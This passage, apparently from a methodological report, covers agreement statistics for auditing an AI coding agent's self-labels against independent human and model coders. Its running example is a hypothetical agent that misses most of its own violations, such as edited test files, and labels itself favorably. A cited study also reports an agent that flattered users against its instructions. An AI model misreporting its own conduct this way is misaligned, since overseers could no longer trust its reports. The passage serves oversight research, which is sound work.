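Suppose the two error counts are reversed for a second agent, which misses 2 violations and raises 12 false alarms. Percent agreement is still 0.93, and κ, π, α and AC1 are also unchanged. But sensitivity rises from 0.40 to 0.80, while the share of reports that are right falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The second agent's labels are better for choosing which tasks to review.

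A coefficient that treats the two coders symmetrically cannot distinguish these agents, so an overseer should look at the two error cells before α. The overseer can also use those cells to correct the company's count of 600 violations, a calculation that belongs in the discussion of sampling.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four models judged whether answers to medical questions made proper allowance for missing information. On 50 answers that clinicians also rated, the judges' agreement with the human consensus was poor, with κ between 0.20 and 0.43. Because κ doesn't measure which side was more lenient, approval rates are also needed. The judges approved 66% to 84% of the answers, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Compared with the stricter clinician, the judges made the medical models look safer than they were, but whether a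 given judge was lenient depends partly on whose labels serve as the reference.

### Thresholds and precision

The usual thresholds for α are 0.80 for reliable data and 0.667 for tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, they come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, and an influential 1996 article by Jean Carletta brought them into language research. Krippendorff was very cautious about the lower figure from the start, and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more generous scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, which labels values between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". The company's 0.50 is therefore moderate on the Landis and Koch scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's thresholds. Neither standard considers how much a mistake would harm the company.

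The thresholds also don't apply to other coefficients. The agent that never reports a violation would score above 0.80 on AC1. Even when α is above 0.80, the remaining errors can be harmful. If the agent reported 14 of the 20 violations and raised no false alarms, α would be 0.81, although the agent had missed 30% of its violations and every error was in its own favor.

A confidence interval is more useful than a test of whether agreement is better than chance. Hayes and Krippendorff call that test irrelevant to reliability, which depends on how far the labels fall short of perfect agreement. For the 200-task audit, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval for κ of about 0.28 to 0.72, which is too wide to show whether κ is above or below 0.667. The interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.22 to 0.61. Both intervals are wide because only 20 of the 200 tasks contained a violation.

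Hayes and Krippendorff recommend calculating the interval for α by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing thousands of random samples from the coded data, with repetition, and calculating α for each. This also gives the probability that the true α is below a chosen minimum. In their example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles and α was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. There was a 95% probability that the true α was below 0.80 and about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. So the data were good enough for a project that needs a minimum of 0.70, but not 0.80.

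If 15 of the company's tasks come from one project with one confusing rule, the agent may make the same mistake in all of them, so they give less information than 15 unrelated tasks. Afrasyab had this problem because the 50 rated answers came from only 33 different prompts, and dealt with it by resampling prompts instead of single answers. The company could resample whole projects instead of single tasks.

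### Several categories, several labels, and degrees

The company's other variable, outcome, has five labels, so the two-by-two table becomes a five-by-five *confusion table*, with a row for each self-label and a column for each of the coder's labels. The cell to read first counts the cases that the agent labeled "completed" and the coder labeled "not completed", because an overall coefficient for unordered categories gives that error no more weight than a mix-up between "partly completed" and "not completed".

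The company should also calculate agreement for each category separately, treating each as a yes-or-no question, because a high overall figure can hide weak agreement on some categories. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) had 46 models label the needs expressed in 150 synthetic interviews with refugees, and compared the labels with a human reference. Several models matched experienced human coders on overall α, but models varied in how well they recognized needs expressed indirectly and concerns about safety or discrimination. Marston and colleagues concluded that overall figures were not enough to decide whether to use a model. They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o agreed with human coders 96% of the time on average. The mean κ was 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so some individual results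 were much weaker.

Some schemes allow several labels for one item. Suppose the company lists ten kinds of violation. For one task, the agent marks "edited a test", while the coder marks both "edited a test" and "deleted a file". *Hamming agreement* counts every label, including those both left blank, so the two agree on nine out of ten. If violations are rare, this measure will nearly always be high. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of labels they share by the number either of them used, which gives one out of two. A stricter variant called MASI lowers the score further when the two sets don't match exactly.

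In a small worked example from Menzner and Leidner, three people labeled four sentences using 31 types of bias. Hamming agreement was 0.91, a π-type coefficient was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.90. Nobody used 20 of the 31 types, and without those 20, AC1 fell to 0.65 while the π-type coefficient stayed at 0.23. Four sentences are too few to judge the annotators, but the example shows that adding labels for violations that never happen can raise AC1. The π-type coefficient is a weighted average over the labels that gives very rare labels the least weight, which is a weakness because the worst violations may well be the rarest. This is another reason to publish an agreement figure for every label.

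On a severity scale, some disagreements are larger than others. If the agent calls a violation "minor" and the coder calls it "serious", they are closer than if the coder had called it "severe". Krippendorff's α can weight each disagreement by the distance between the two categories. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, the five people rated each article on a four-point scale of how likely a candidate was to win. Their ratings had an α of 0.48 when the categories were treated as unordered and 0.76 when they were treated as ordered. The second value was higher because most disagreements were only one step apart.

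Weighting κ to give partial credit for near misses doesn't solve the rare-category problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators gave the same score 78.6% of the time on one quality scale and never differed by more than a point. Weighted κ was still −0.11 because nearly all the scores were the same. Weighting can also hide an important error. If a "serious" violation goes into a weekly report and a "severe" one means waking an engineer, confusing them is an error of only one step, but it changes how the company responds. The company should then test that boundary as a yes-or-no question.

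### Twenty-one model judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares raw and chance-corrected agreement for 21 models that judged other models' answers on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. On one of these, MT-Bench, a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. The judges' raw agreement with human labels was between 0.79 and 0.85, but their chance-corrected agreement (κ) was only 0.38 to 0.51. The drop was 34 to 41 points for every judge.

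Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap to chance correction. They write that MT-Bench has three balanced labels and a chance level of about one third, so that raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a κ near 0.48. But with a chance level of one third, raw agreement of 0.85 gives a κ of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. With two balanced labels, it gives 0.70. For κ to be 0.48, expected agreement would have to be about 0.71, and with two labels that would require one of them to cover more than 80% of the items. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise the agreement expected by chance, but balance lowers it.

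The treatment of ties appears to explain the rest of the gap between raw agreement and κ. The raw measure leaves out every item that the human labeled a tie. The paper describes κ as the standard formula applied to the human labels, with no such exclusion, and lists the MT-Bench labels as first answer, second answer and tie, so the two numbers appear to cover different items. Results from RewardBench, which has no ties, support this reading. The best judge there had raw agreement of 0.956 and a κ of 0.898, close to the 0.91 that chance correction alone would give with two balanced labels.

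*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the original MT-Bench paper, reports agreement between GPT-4 and people both ways, along with the agreement expected from random judges. These figures can be used to estimate how much each factor contributes.

| MT-Bench, GPT-4 and people | Raw agreement | Random judges | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
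| With ties | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The drop from 0.85 to 0.49 is 36 points, about the size of the gap that Norman and colleagues found. Correcting for chance first removes 15 points, and putting the ties back removes another 21. In the other order, the ties account for 19 points and the correction for 17. Either way, chance correction explains a little less than half of the drop. The split may be somewhat different for the 21 newer judges. The 2023 paper also counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places.

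Ties lower agreement so much because judges and people rarely call them on the same votes. The 2023 figures, which cover 1,343 votes with ties and 859 without, imply that GPT-4 and the human agreed on only about a third of the votes where at least one of them called a tie. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that a later model, GPT-4.1, called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. A judge that calls so few ties gets nearly every human tie wrong. Those errors lower κ but don't affect a raw measure that drops human ties. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), raw agreement between two model judges on one comparison rose from 30.5% to 86.5% when a tie counted as agreeing with any verdict.

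Norman and colleagues are still right that 0.85 overstates how well the judges agreed with people. But people on MT-Bench agreed with one another on only 63% of votes with ties included, or about 0.45 after correcting for chance. By that measure, the judges' κ of 0.48 means they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

The company's "cannot tell" label works much like a tie. If the company drops those tasks from percent agreement but keeps them in α, the two figures will differ for reasons unrelated to chance. The company should calculate every measure on the same tasks and report separately how often each coder used "cannot tell". Recoding "cannot tell" as "no rule broken" would be worse, because it would turn a missing answer into a match with most of the other labels.

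### Repeat runs of one model

Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the models judge the same items several times. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent, with an α of 0.992 between its runs on MT-Bench. But it changed its verdict on 19% of items when the two answers swapped places. It was reliably favoring one position, which is a problem of validity.

Repeat runs measure only stability, so counting them as extra coders is misleading. Suppose the company has its agent label each of the 200 tasks ten times, gets the same answers every time, and calculates α for eleven "coders", ten of them the agent. The agent still misses 12 of the 20 violations, but α rises from 0.50 to 0.88 because 45 of the 55 pairs of coders now pair the agent with itself. Even three runs would lift α to 0.70, past the threshold for tentative conclusions. The company can use repeat runs to find tasks on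 which the agent's labels vary, but it should report that stability separately and use only one label per task from the agent when comparing it with other coders.

### What to report

The full table of counts is the most important thing to publish, because readers can use it to calculate every coefficient and see the direction of the errors. A good report would also include the following.

| Item | In the company's audit |
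|---|---|
| Sample | 200 tasks drawn at random from 10,000, with the date and the version of the codebook |
| Coders | Who they were, and whether they could see the self-labels |
| Error rates | 12 of 20 violations missed; 2 of 10 reports wrong |
| Main coefficient, chosen in advance | α = 0.50, with its interval |
| Percent agreement | 0.93 |
| Exclusions | Number of "cannot tell" labels and missing records, and how each measure treats them |
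| Other variables | A separate table for outcome, and a figure for each kind of violation |

Percent agreement is a poor main measure but still worth including. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports it beside α and κ because safety labels are often lopsided, so a low coefficient could come from either erratic judging or a shortage of positive cases.

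A report should describe the sample because a coefficient applies only to the material it was computed from. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but ranked twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on which answer is objectively correct. Likewise, an α computed on routine bug fixes may not show how the agent labels its conduct on a database migration.

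The best comparison for the company's 0.50 is the agreement between two independent coders on the same tasks. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used this comparison for models that label political texts. Three people applied the same codebooks as the models without discussing any cases, so their agreement showed how consistently careful readers could label the texts from the written rules alone. If two independent coders reach only 0.55 on the company's tasks, the codebook or the records probably need work before the low score can be attributed to the agent. If they reach 0.90, the self-labels are more likely to be the problem.

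## How well language models apply a codebook to other people's text

The agent's α of 0.50 may mean that it judges its own work leniently, or that language models apply codebooks poorly to any material. Much of the evidence on how well models code in general comes from social scientists, who use models to label other people's speeches, news articles and interviews. If models label this material about as well as people do, the agent's low α needs another explanation.

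In 2023, Gilardi and co-authors compared ChatGPT with paid online crowd workers. According to Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, ChatGPT labeled four datasets better than the crowd workers did, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Pangakis and co-authors replied the same year that researchers must validate each new task against human labels, because performance varies from task to task. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, then had GPT-4 repeat 27 labeling tasks from 11 password-protected datasets. Earlier tests had used public data, which may have been in a model's training data along with the answers. Törnberg (2024), in *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers*, found that GPT-4 labeled political Twitter messages better than experts did.

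### Two replications in political science

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu had 15 models relabel the texts of 14 published political science studies. The models had between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their α with the original labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, and α between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Models with at least 12 billion parameters were more reliable than smaller ones. These figures come from a reader's notes on the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, and Yang (2025) summarized the findings in an online thread.

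Those α values are low, but they measure only how closely a model's labels match the ones that the original researchers used. In some studies, those labels came from an older kind of trained classifier, not from people. A low α doesn't show whether the errors are in the model's labels or the original ones.

Nakamura and colleagues collected new human labels instead. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a text was about taxes. The three authors, all doctoral students, labeled the texts themselves and compared their labels with those of 13 models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

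The people agreed well about some concepts, such as negative campaigning (α = 0.87), and hardly at all about others, such as emotive rhetoric (α = −0.02). In the seven studies where they agreed most, their average α was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, their average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44.

The models matched the human coders, but the human coders often disagreed with each other. Their agreement passed 0.667, Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions, in only three of the 14 studies. The coders had no training or practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues expect a trained team would have agreed more. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the codebooks from the published articles, which might have favored the models, although the main findings held for three studies with their original, more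 detailed codebooks.

In the seven harder studies, models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. This can happen just because a model is more consistent than people are. If two people each arrive at the usual reading of a text 80% of the time, and their slips are independent, they will agree with each other on 68% of texts. A model that arrives at the usual reading 95% of the time will agree with each of them on 77%.

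The models also did worse on texts that people disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues set one of three people aside, checked whether the other two agreed, and compared each model with the person they had set aside. In the studies with higher human agreement, models matched that person on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and on 66% where they differed. There were only two labels, so when the other two differed, the third person's label was always the majority label. The 66% is therefore how often models chose the majority label on a divided text, compared with 50% for guessing.

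Nakamura and colleagues also had 165 crowd workers label 20 texts each. The workers too disagreed most about the texts that divided the three coders, but they agreed with those coders less than the models did.

### Interviews and sarcastic posts

Marston and colleagues used more experienced coders and less disputed reference labels. Two people who had coded humanitarian interviews before chose the main need in each of the 150 synthetic interviews from nine categories, such as food, education and discrimination. They disagreed on only eight interviews (α was 0.94), and a lead researcher settled those. In April 2026, 32 of the 46 model configurations reached at least 0.80 against the final labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.92, and Mistral Large 3 lowest, at 0.17.

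Marston and colleagues describe the better models as comparable to experienced coders. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the settled labels 93% of the time. The two human coders disagreed on only eight interviews, so they must have matched the settled labels on 95% to 97% of interviews on average. But this comparison favors the human coders, because the settled labels are mostly their own. A third coder who had no part in making those labels would give a fairer human score.

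Most of the models' mistakes were mild. In 6.6% of its codings, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a need that the speaker had presented as important but secondary, and in only 0.9% it chose one that the interview never raised. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, had also written the interviews from the researchers' outlines. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since nine of the other 13 models in the detailed comparison had a higher α. KoboToolbox, the organization behind the study, has built AI coding into its own software, so it has an interest in the result.

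Haman's benchmark, ContentBench, produced the highest scores. In September 2025, Haman gave 59 inexpensive models 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research to sort into praise, criticism, sarcastic criticism, questions and remarks on procedure. The ten best models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, matched them on 80% of the half of the posts split equally among the five categories.

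The reference labels came from three stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same label, then looked over the results for obvious errors. Requiring agreement removes borderline posts, so the scores apply to clear cases. But in the balanced half, it removed only 18 of 518 candidates. Those posts were already clear because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written each one to fit one category and make a single point that a person could easily interpret.

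The company would face a bigger problem if it built a reference this way from its own records. Real tasks include vague messages to the user and rules that only partly apply. Three models might well disagree about how to label such tasks, and dropping the tasks they disagree on would remove many of those where the agent's self-label is most doubtful.

### What changes a model's labels

When a language model codes text, its answer depends on more than the text itself. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 the same two descriptions of a business and asked them to choose A or B, while varying the question, the role assigned to the model and other details.

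| What changed | Comparison | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | "more likely to succeed" or "better written" | 13 |
| Role | investor or founder | 16 |
| Role | founder or environmental activist | 85 |
| Phrasing | reordered clauses against other versions of the question | 8 to 28 |
| Phrasing | synonyms | 3, within chance |
| Added detail | a famous backer or an unknown one | 13 |
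| Repeated runs | 100 identical requests to GPT-4o | 24, from lowest to highest |
| Model | Gemini 2.0 Flash or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 |

Camuffo and colleagues summarize these effects as shifts of 12 to 85 points. Some of the shifts are reasonable because the request changed. An activist and a founder could well disagree about which business will succeed, a well-written plan may describe a bad business, and even a famous backer is arguably evidence of future success. The shift from reordering clauses is harder to justify, because the meaning of the question did not change.

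These results all come from one pair of descriptions with no correct answer, so they show how far a judgment can move, not how often a coder would be wrong. Camuffo and colleagues also report an average κ of 0.03 between models, but this figure means little because κ measures whether coders tell items apart in the same way, and here every item was the same pair. They acknowledge in a footnote that κ is strictly meant for distinct items.

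An explicit codebook seems to reduce the effect of prompt wording. Yang reports that changes in prompt format had a small effect, though smaller models and reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) were more sensitive. Adding a few labeled examples helped only slightly. Nakamura and colleagues found that stating clear rules mattered much more than giving the model a role. For most models, small changes in the prompt altered labels more often on texts that the human labelers had also disagreed about, so wording appears to matter most where the codebook leaves the answer open.

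The choice of model still matters a lot. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), models judged whether fragments of political news attributed events to Russian officials. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open models from 2025, disagreed on half of the fragments. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that the choice of model also changes later statistical results in ways that are hard to predict. Changing one model's settings can even make its labels differ as if two different coders had produced them. Marston and colleagues ran several models with and without extended reasoning.

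| Model | α without reasoning | α with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Given these gaps, the company should report the coder's exact version, settings and prompt, not just the name "Claude Haiku 4.5". It should also expect to repeat its checks because, as Haman notes, companies routinely update or withdraw the models they offer online.

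Variation between repeated runs is a smaller problem for capable models. In the study by Marston and colleagues, the models that reached 0.80 gave each interview the same label in all seven runs, while Mistral Large 3 gave a third of the interviews two or three different labels. The 24-point range for GPT-4o is also less serious than it looks, because its probability of choosing A stayed between 0.68 and 0.92, which made A the likelier answer every time. Its label would have changed between runs only if it were drawn at random from those probabilities instead of always being the likelier one.

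### Ambiguous tasks and weak models

When a model coder disagrees with the reference, the company needs to know whether to replace the model or rewrite the codebook. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate errors due to an ambiguous task from errors specific to the model. Their method applies to ordered scales, such as a severity rating. New human coders, who had no part in making the reference, label a small sample from the model's instructions. The method then compares their error rate, *h*, with the model's, *m*:

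errors due to the task = *h* × *m* / (*h* + *m*)

errors specific to the model = *m* − errors due to the task

It does this separately for *boundary errors*, which are one level off, and *conceptual errors*, which are two or more levels off. Suppose a model coder rates the severity of the company's violations and is one level off in 20% of cases, while the new human coders are one level off in 10%. The formula attributes 6.7 of the model's 20 percentage points to the task and 13.3 to the model.

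Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 on four education tasks, such as rating the grammar of sentences by language learners. GPT-5 made fewer errors on all four. Nearly all of the improvement was in the model-specific part of the error, and the part due to the task changed by less than one point. They take this as support for the method, because a better model should make fewer errors of its own without making the task clearer.

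But the formula produces much of this pattern by itself. If the model coder's error rate in the example falls from 20% to 10%, the part due to the task falls from 6.7 to 5 points and the model-specific part from 13.3 to 5. The formula therefore counts 8.3 of the 10 points of improvement as model-specific, whatever caused them. It also counts half of the model's errors as model-specific when the model makes exactly as many errors as people do.

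A more basic weakness is that the formula uses only the two error rates and ignores which items the errors fall on. People and models could make mistakes on different items, and the formula would still attribute some of the model's errors to a shared difficulty. The comparison by Nakamura and colleagues is better evidence on this point because it is done text by text. The company could do something similar by having three people independently label its 200 audited tasks. If all three agree on a task and a model coder differs, the model is probably at fault. If the people disagree with each other, the company should look at the codebook first.

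Ambiguity that seems inherent in a task may also come from its instructions. In one of the 14 studies, three people labeled whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, and agreement among them was only 0.27. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose to 0.64, and several recent models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, two small models from 2024, did worse with the longer instructions. The result suggests that a better codebook can remove many of the task-driven errors that Xu and colleagues call largely unavoidable.

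The distinction between boundary and conceptual errors is useful even without the formula. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary when most errors are one level off, and revising the definition when most are further off. Their evidence for this advice is thin, because it comes from four tasks and the main human results use only 20 items from each.

### Which categories models code about as well as people

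Models do best when the text states the evidence explicitly. According to the notes on the paper by Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu, agreement was high on such tasks and low on tasks that require inference. Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, had a model sort software engineering papers by the problem they studied, using 22 codes. On 88 papers, two people agreed with each other at κ 0.62, and the model agreed with one at 0.64 and the other at 0.80. A second variable recorded whether a paper applied AI, supported its use or questioned it. On that variable, the two people agreed at 0.68, and the model agreed with them at 0.59 and 0.68. The model did at least as well as the people on the first variable and no better on the second, but 88 papers are too few to conclude much from that difference.

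Language models used to be clearly weak at recognizing implied meaning, and many cheaper models still are. The 59 models Haman tested correctly labeled 93% to 96% of the posts in each of the other categories, but on average only 52% of the sarcastic criticism. One sarcastic post warmly praised a result as robust so long as participant 12 stayed in the sample. Only 12 models labeled it as sarcasm, and the rest labeled it as genuine praise. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, identified 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts, while several of the best models identified all of them.

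Some language models can now interpret implied meaning. Törnberg found that GPT-4 could interpret unspoken references in political messages. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues compared models with outsourced coders on Spanish news articles. The models' labels came closer to expert labels than the coders' labels did, particularly on tasks that required understanding context, such as spotting subtle political criticism.

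Categories about which careful readers disagree are a different problem, because there is no agreed answer for a stronger model to find. Emotive rhetoric is one example. Another comes from *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), in which non-experts labeled evaluative language in TED talks. They did better on expressions of feeling than on judgments of people's character or conduct, where they reached the study's threshold of 0.50 in only one subject area. Models did better than the non-experts on some classes, but the paper still warns against treating them as a cure-all.

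There is less evidence about categories that a codebook defines in an unusual way. Halterman and Keith found that small models often used a label's everyday meaning instead of the codebook's definition, as did Mishra and colleagues. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately included one hard case, the specialized concept of treating climate change as a security issue, but one concept is not enough to establish whether newer models have overcome the problem.

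In the company's scheme, a capable model should code "the agent edited a forbidden test file" about as well as a person, since the record contains the edit. But one of the agent's records may contain 200 actions, only one of which breaks a rule. These studies used texts such as posts, news, interviews and summaries of papers, and didn't test whether a model finds that one action.

### Why the results conflict

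The studies differ in their models, their reference labels and the people they used for comparison.

| Study | Models | Reference | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu | 15 models, from 2025 or earlier | Original labels, from people or older classifiers | α 0.12 to 0.41 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 12 models, July 2024 to April 2026 (without Mistral 7B) | Three untrained coders, one at a time | α 0.29 to 0.64 |
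| Marston and colleagues | 46 configurations available in April 2026 | Two experienced coders, with disagreements settled | α 0.17 to 0.92 |
| Haman | The ten best of 59 inexpensive models, September 2025 | Three stronger models in full agreement | 97% to 99.8%, not corrected for chance |

A model's score depends partly on the reference labels it is compared with. When those labels come from an older classifier, a model is marked wrong for avoiding the classifier's errors, which may partly explain the low figures in the first row. Reference labels on which three leading models already agree raise scores, because the comparison misses mistakes that all the models share.

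Whether models code "as well as people" also depends on which people they are compared with. The models in these studies beat crowd workers and outsourced coders, and they matched doctoral students who had only the written codebook. Marston's experienced coders agreed with each other at 0.94, and none of the 46 configurations agreed that closely with the settled labels. An α of 0.62 would match human coding in Nakamura and colleagues' study but fall far below it in Marston and colleagues' study, so a formal test of whether a model can replace a human coder has to specify which human coders are the comparison.

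Rare categories also lower α, as they did in the company's audit. In four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and α was below 0.45 even though the people agreed on more than 85% of the labels.

An α from another study is therefore a poor baseline for the agent's 0.50. A fairer baseline is the α of a model coder labeling the same 200 tasks, because violations are just as rare and the coder is not labeling its own work.

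## Choosing independent coders and testing whether a model can be one

To learn why the agent's α is only 0.50, the company needs good reference labels for its 200 audited tasks. A program can supply some by inspecting the files each task left behind, and trained people or another model can supply the rest. These sources can detect different things. The company should accept a model as a coder only after testing it against people.

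### What programs, people and models can see

A program that compares files before and after a task can check all 10,000 tasks at almost no cost, and it will catch every test file that ends up changed. But it checks only for what its author thought of. The codebook also counts it as a violation when an agent edits a test and restores it before finishing. The comparison would miss this, so the program must also read the log of commands. A person or a model must still judge whether the agent followed rules such as "ask before making a large change."

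Keeping only the rules that a program can check could mislead the company about how well the model follows its instructions. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) coded all 17,930 turns of conversation between people reflecting on their careers and an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent kept to easily checked rules, such as a cap on the length of its replies, so a program that measured reply length would have found good compliance. But the agent praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, although its instructions told it not to flatter them and to challenge them gently.

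Nepal and colleagues first had two people apply the coding scheme for rules about manner, to establish that it was reliable. They then compared labels from two families of models with those people's labels, one variable at a time, before using the models to label the full set. The company could divide its own work in a similar way.

| What the label depends on | Example | Source of reference labels | Main weakness |
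|---|---|---|---|
| Files or logged commands | Did the agent change a forbidden file? | A program | Misses whatever nobody told it to check |
| The meaning of a message | Did a vague message count as asking? | Trained people | Too slow for 10,000 tasks |
| Specialist quality | Is the fix fit to use? | Experts on the project | Few, expensive, and may disagree |
| Meaning, across many tasks | Did the agent ask, on all 10,000 tasks? | A model tested against people | May make the same mistakes as the agent |

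### Choosing and briefing people

Two people are enough to calculate α, but when they disagree, their labels don't show whose reading is closer to the usual one. For this reason, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using at least three people when deciding whether a model can replace a person.

Training can be short if the codebook is good. The two students who coded for Parikh received the codebook, a one-page sheet and a 45-minute session on a worked example. But their agreement with Parikh and each other was only 0.46, so more practice might have helped.

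Hiding the self-label from coders takes some care because the agent often repeats it in prose, as in a closing message such as "I fixed the bug without touching the tests." Coders should therefore label conduct from the commands and file changes first, and open the closing message afterward to apply the rules that concern the message itself. If the company has added suspicious tasks to the sample, it should also hide which ones they are. In the medical study, Afrasyab hid from the clinicians both the name of the model that wrote each answer and the verdicts of the model judges.

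The expertise coders need depends on the category. Parikh used no specialists and considers that suitable for conduct anyone can judge, but not for clinical, legal or financial material. Anyone who can read a list of changed files can find an edited test, but only an engineer who knows the project can judge whether a fix is fit to use. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, since Afrasyab's two independent clinicians agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.47.

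### Tasks with more than one reasonable label

Careful experts still disagree on some tasks because two labels fit about equally well. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of disagreement from those caused by lapses of attention and by real differences in how people understand the question. When coders can choose only one label, all three kinds of disagreement look the same in the data.

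Forcing coders to choose one label can also make the company pick the wrong model coder. Suppose that in 20 of 100 tasks the agent sent a vague message before a large change, and every careful reader would accept either conduct label. People who have to choose give the agent the benefit of the doubt and write "no rule broken". Model A writes "rule broken" for all 20 and labels the other 80 tasks correctly. Model B agrees with the people on those 20 but gets 10 clear tasks wrong. Percent agreement is 80% for A and 90% for B, although only B gave any wrong labels.

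Guerdan and colleagues found this kind of problem when they used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of text. When they selected a model using the usual agreement measures, it performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. They suggest asking coders to mark every label they would accept (a *response set*). Coders using the company's codebook already flag hard cases, so they could add the second acceptable label to the flag.

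This also gives the company a range for its count. In the audit, the coder found 20 violations. If either label would be reasonable for 6 of those tasks and for 4 of the tasks labeled "no rule broken", the number of violations is between 14 and 24. An agent that gave itself the favorable label on all 10 could defend each choice, but its count would be 14, the lowest in the range.

### Adjudication and its circularity

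When coders disagree, someone usually settles on one reference label, a step called *adjudication*. Researchers often report high agreement with these labels, but the adjudication itself can produce that agreement.

Parikh, one of the three human coders, compared all three coders' manner codes for the 50 conversations with those of the six model coders. Parikh followed one written set of rules, accepting 113 disputed marks and rejecting 73. Agreement among the three sets of human labels rose from 0.46 to 0.79, but Parikh acknowledges that the higher figure mostly measures how consistently one person made the rulings.

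The models also strongly influenced the outcome, since at least three of them had already proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks. Parikh's adjudicated labels matched the models' joint label at 0.83, but some of that agreement arose because the models had drawn attention to those marks.

Parikh offers one piece of evidence that the changes were improvements. After Parikh had adjudicated their own labels, one student coded the conversations without seeing the models' marks. On the two codes that gained the most marks, Parikh's agreement with this student rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80. The models had apparently marked things that Parikh had overlooked and the student noticed unaided. This is good evidence for those two codes, though the student had learned the scheme from Parikh.

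Adjudicating only the disagreements also leaves in place any errors that both coders made. Suppose 25 of the company's 200 tasks contain a violation. A person finds 18 of them and a model finds 19, including 16 of the same ones. Even if the adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly, the reference labels will contain only 21 violations, omitting the 4 that both coders missed. The model will appear to have caught 19 of 21 (90%), when it actually caught 19 of 25 (76%).

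The company can reduce these problems by giving the adjudicator some tasks on which the coders agreed, and by hiding who proposed each label. It should calculate human agreement from people's original labels. Using a model as adjudicator may not help much. Three models agreed with Parikh's rulings at 0.84 to 0.89, but all three had also been coders, so they were partly judging their own labels.

### How often models make the same mistakes

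A second model is most useful as a check on the agent if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, the models' errors matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if errors were random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

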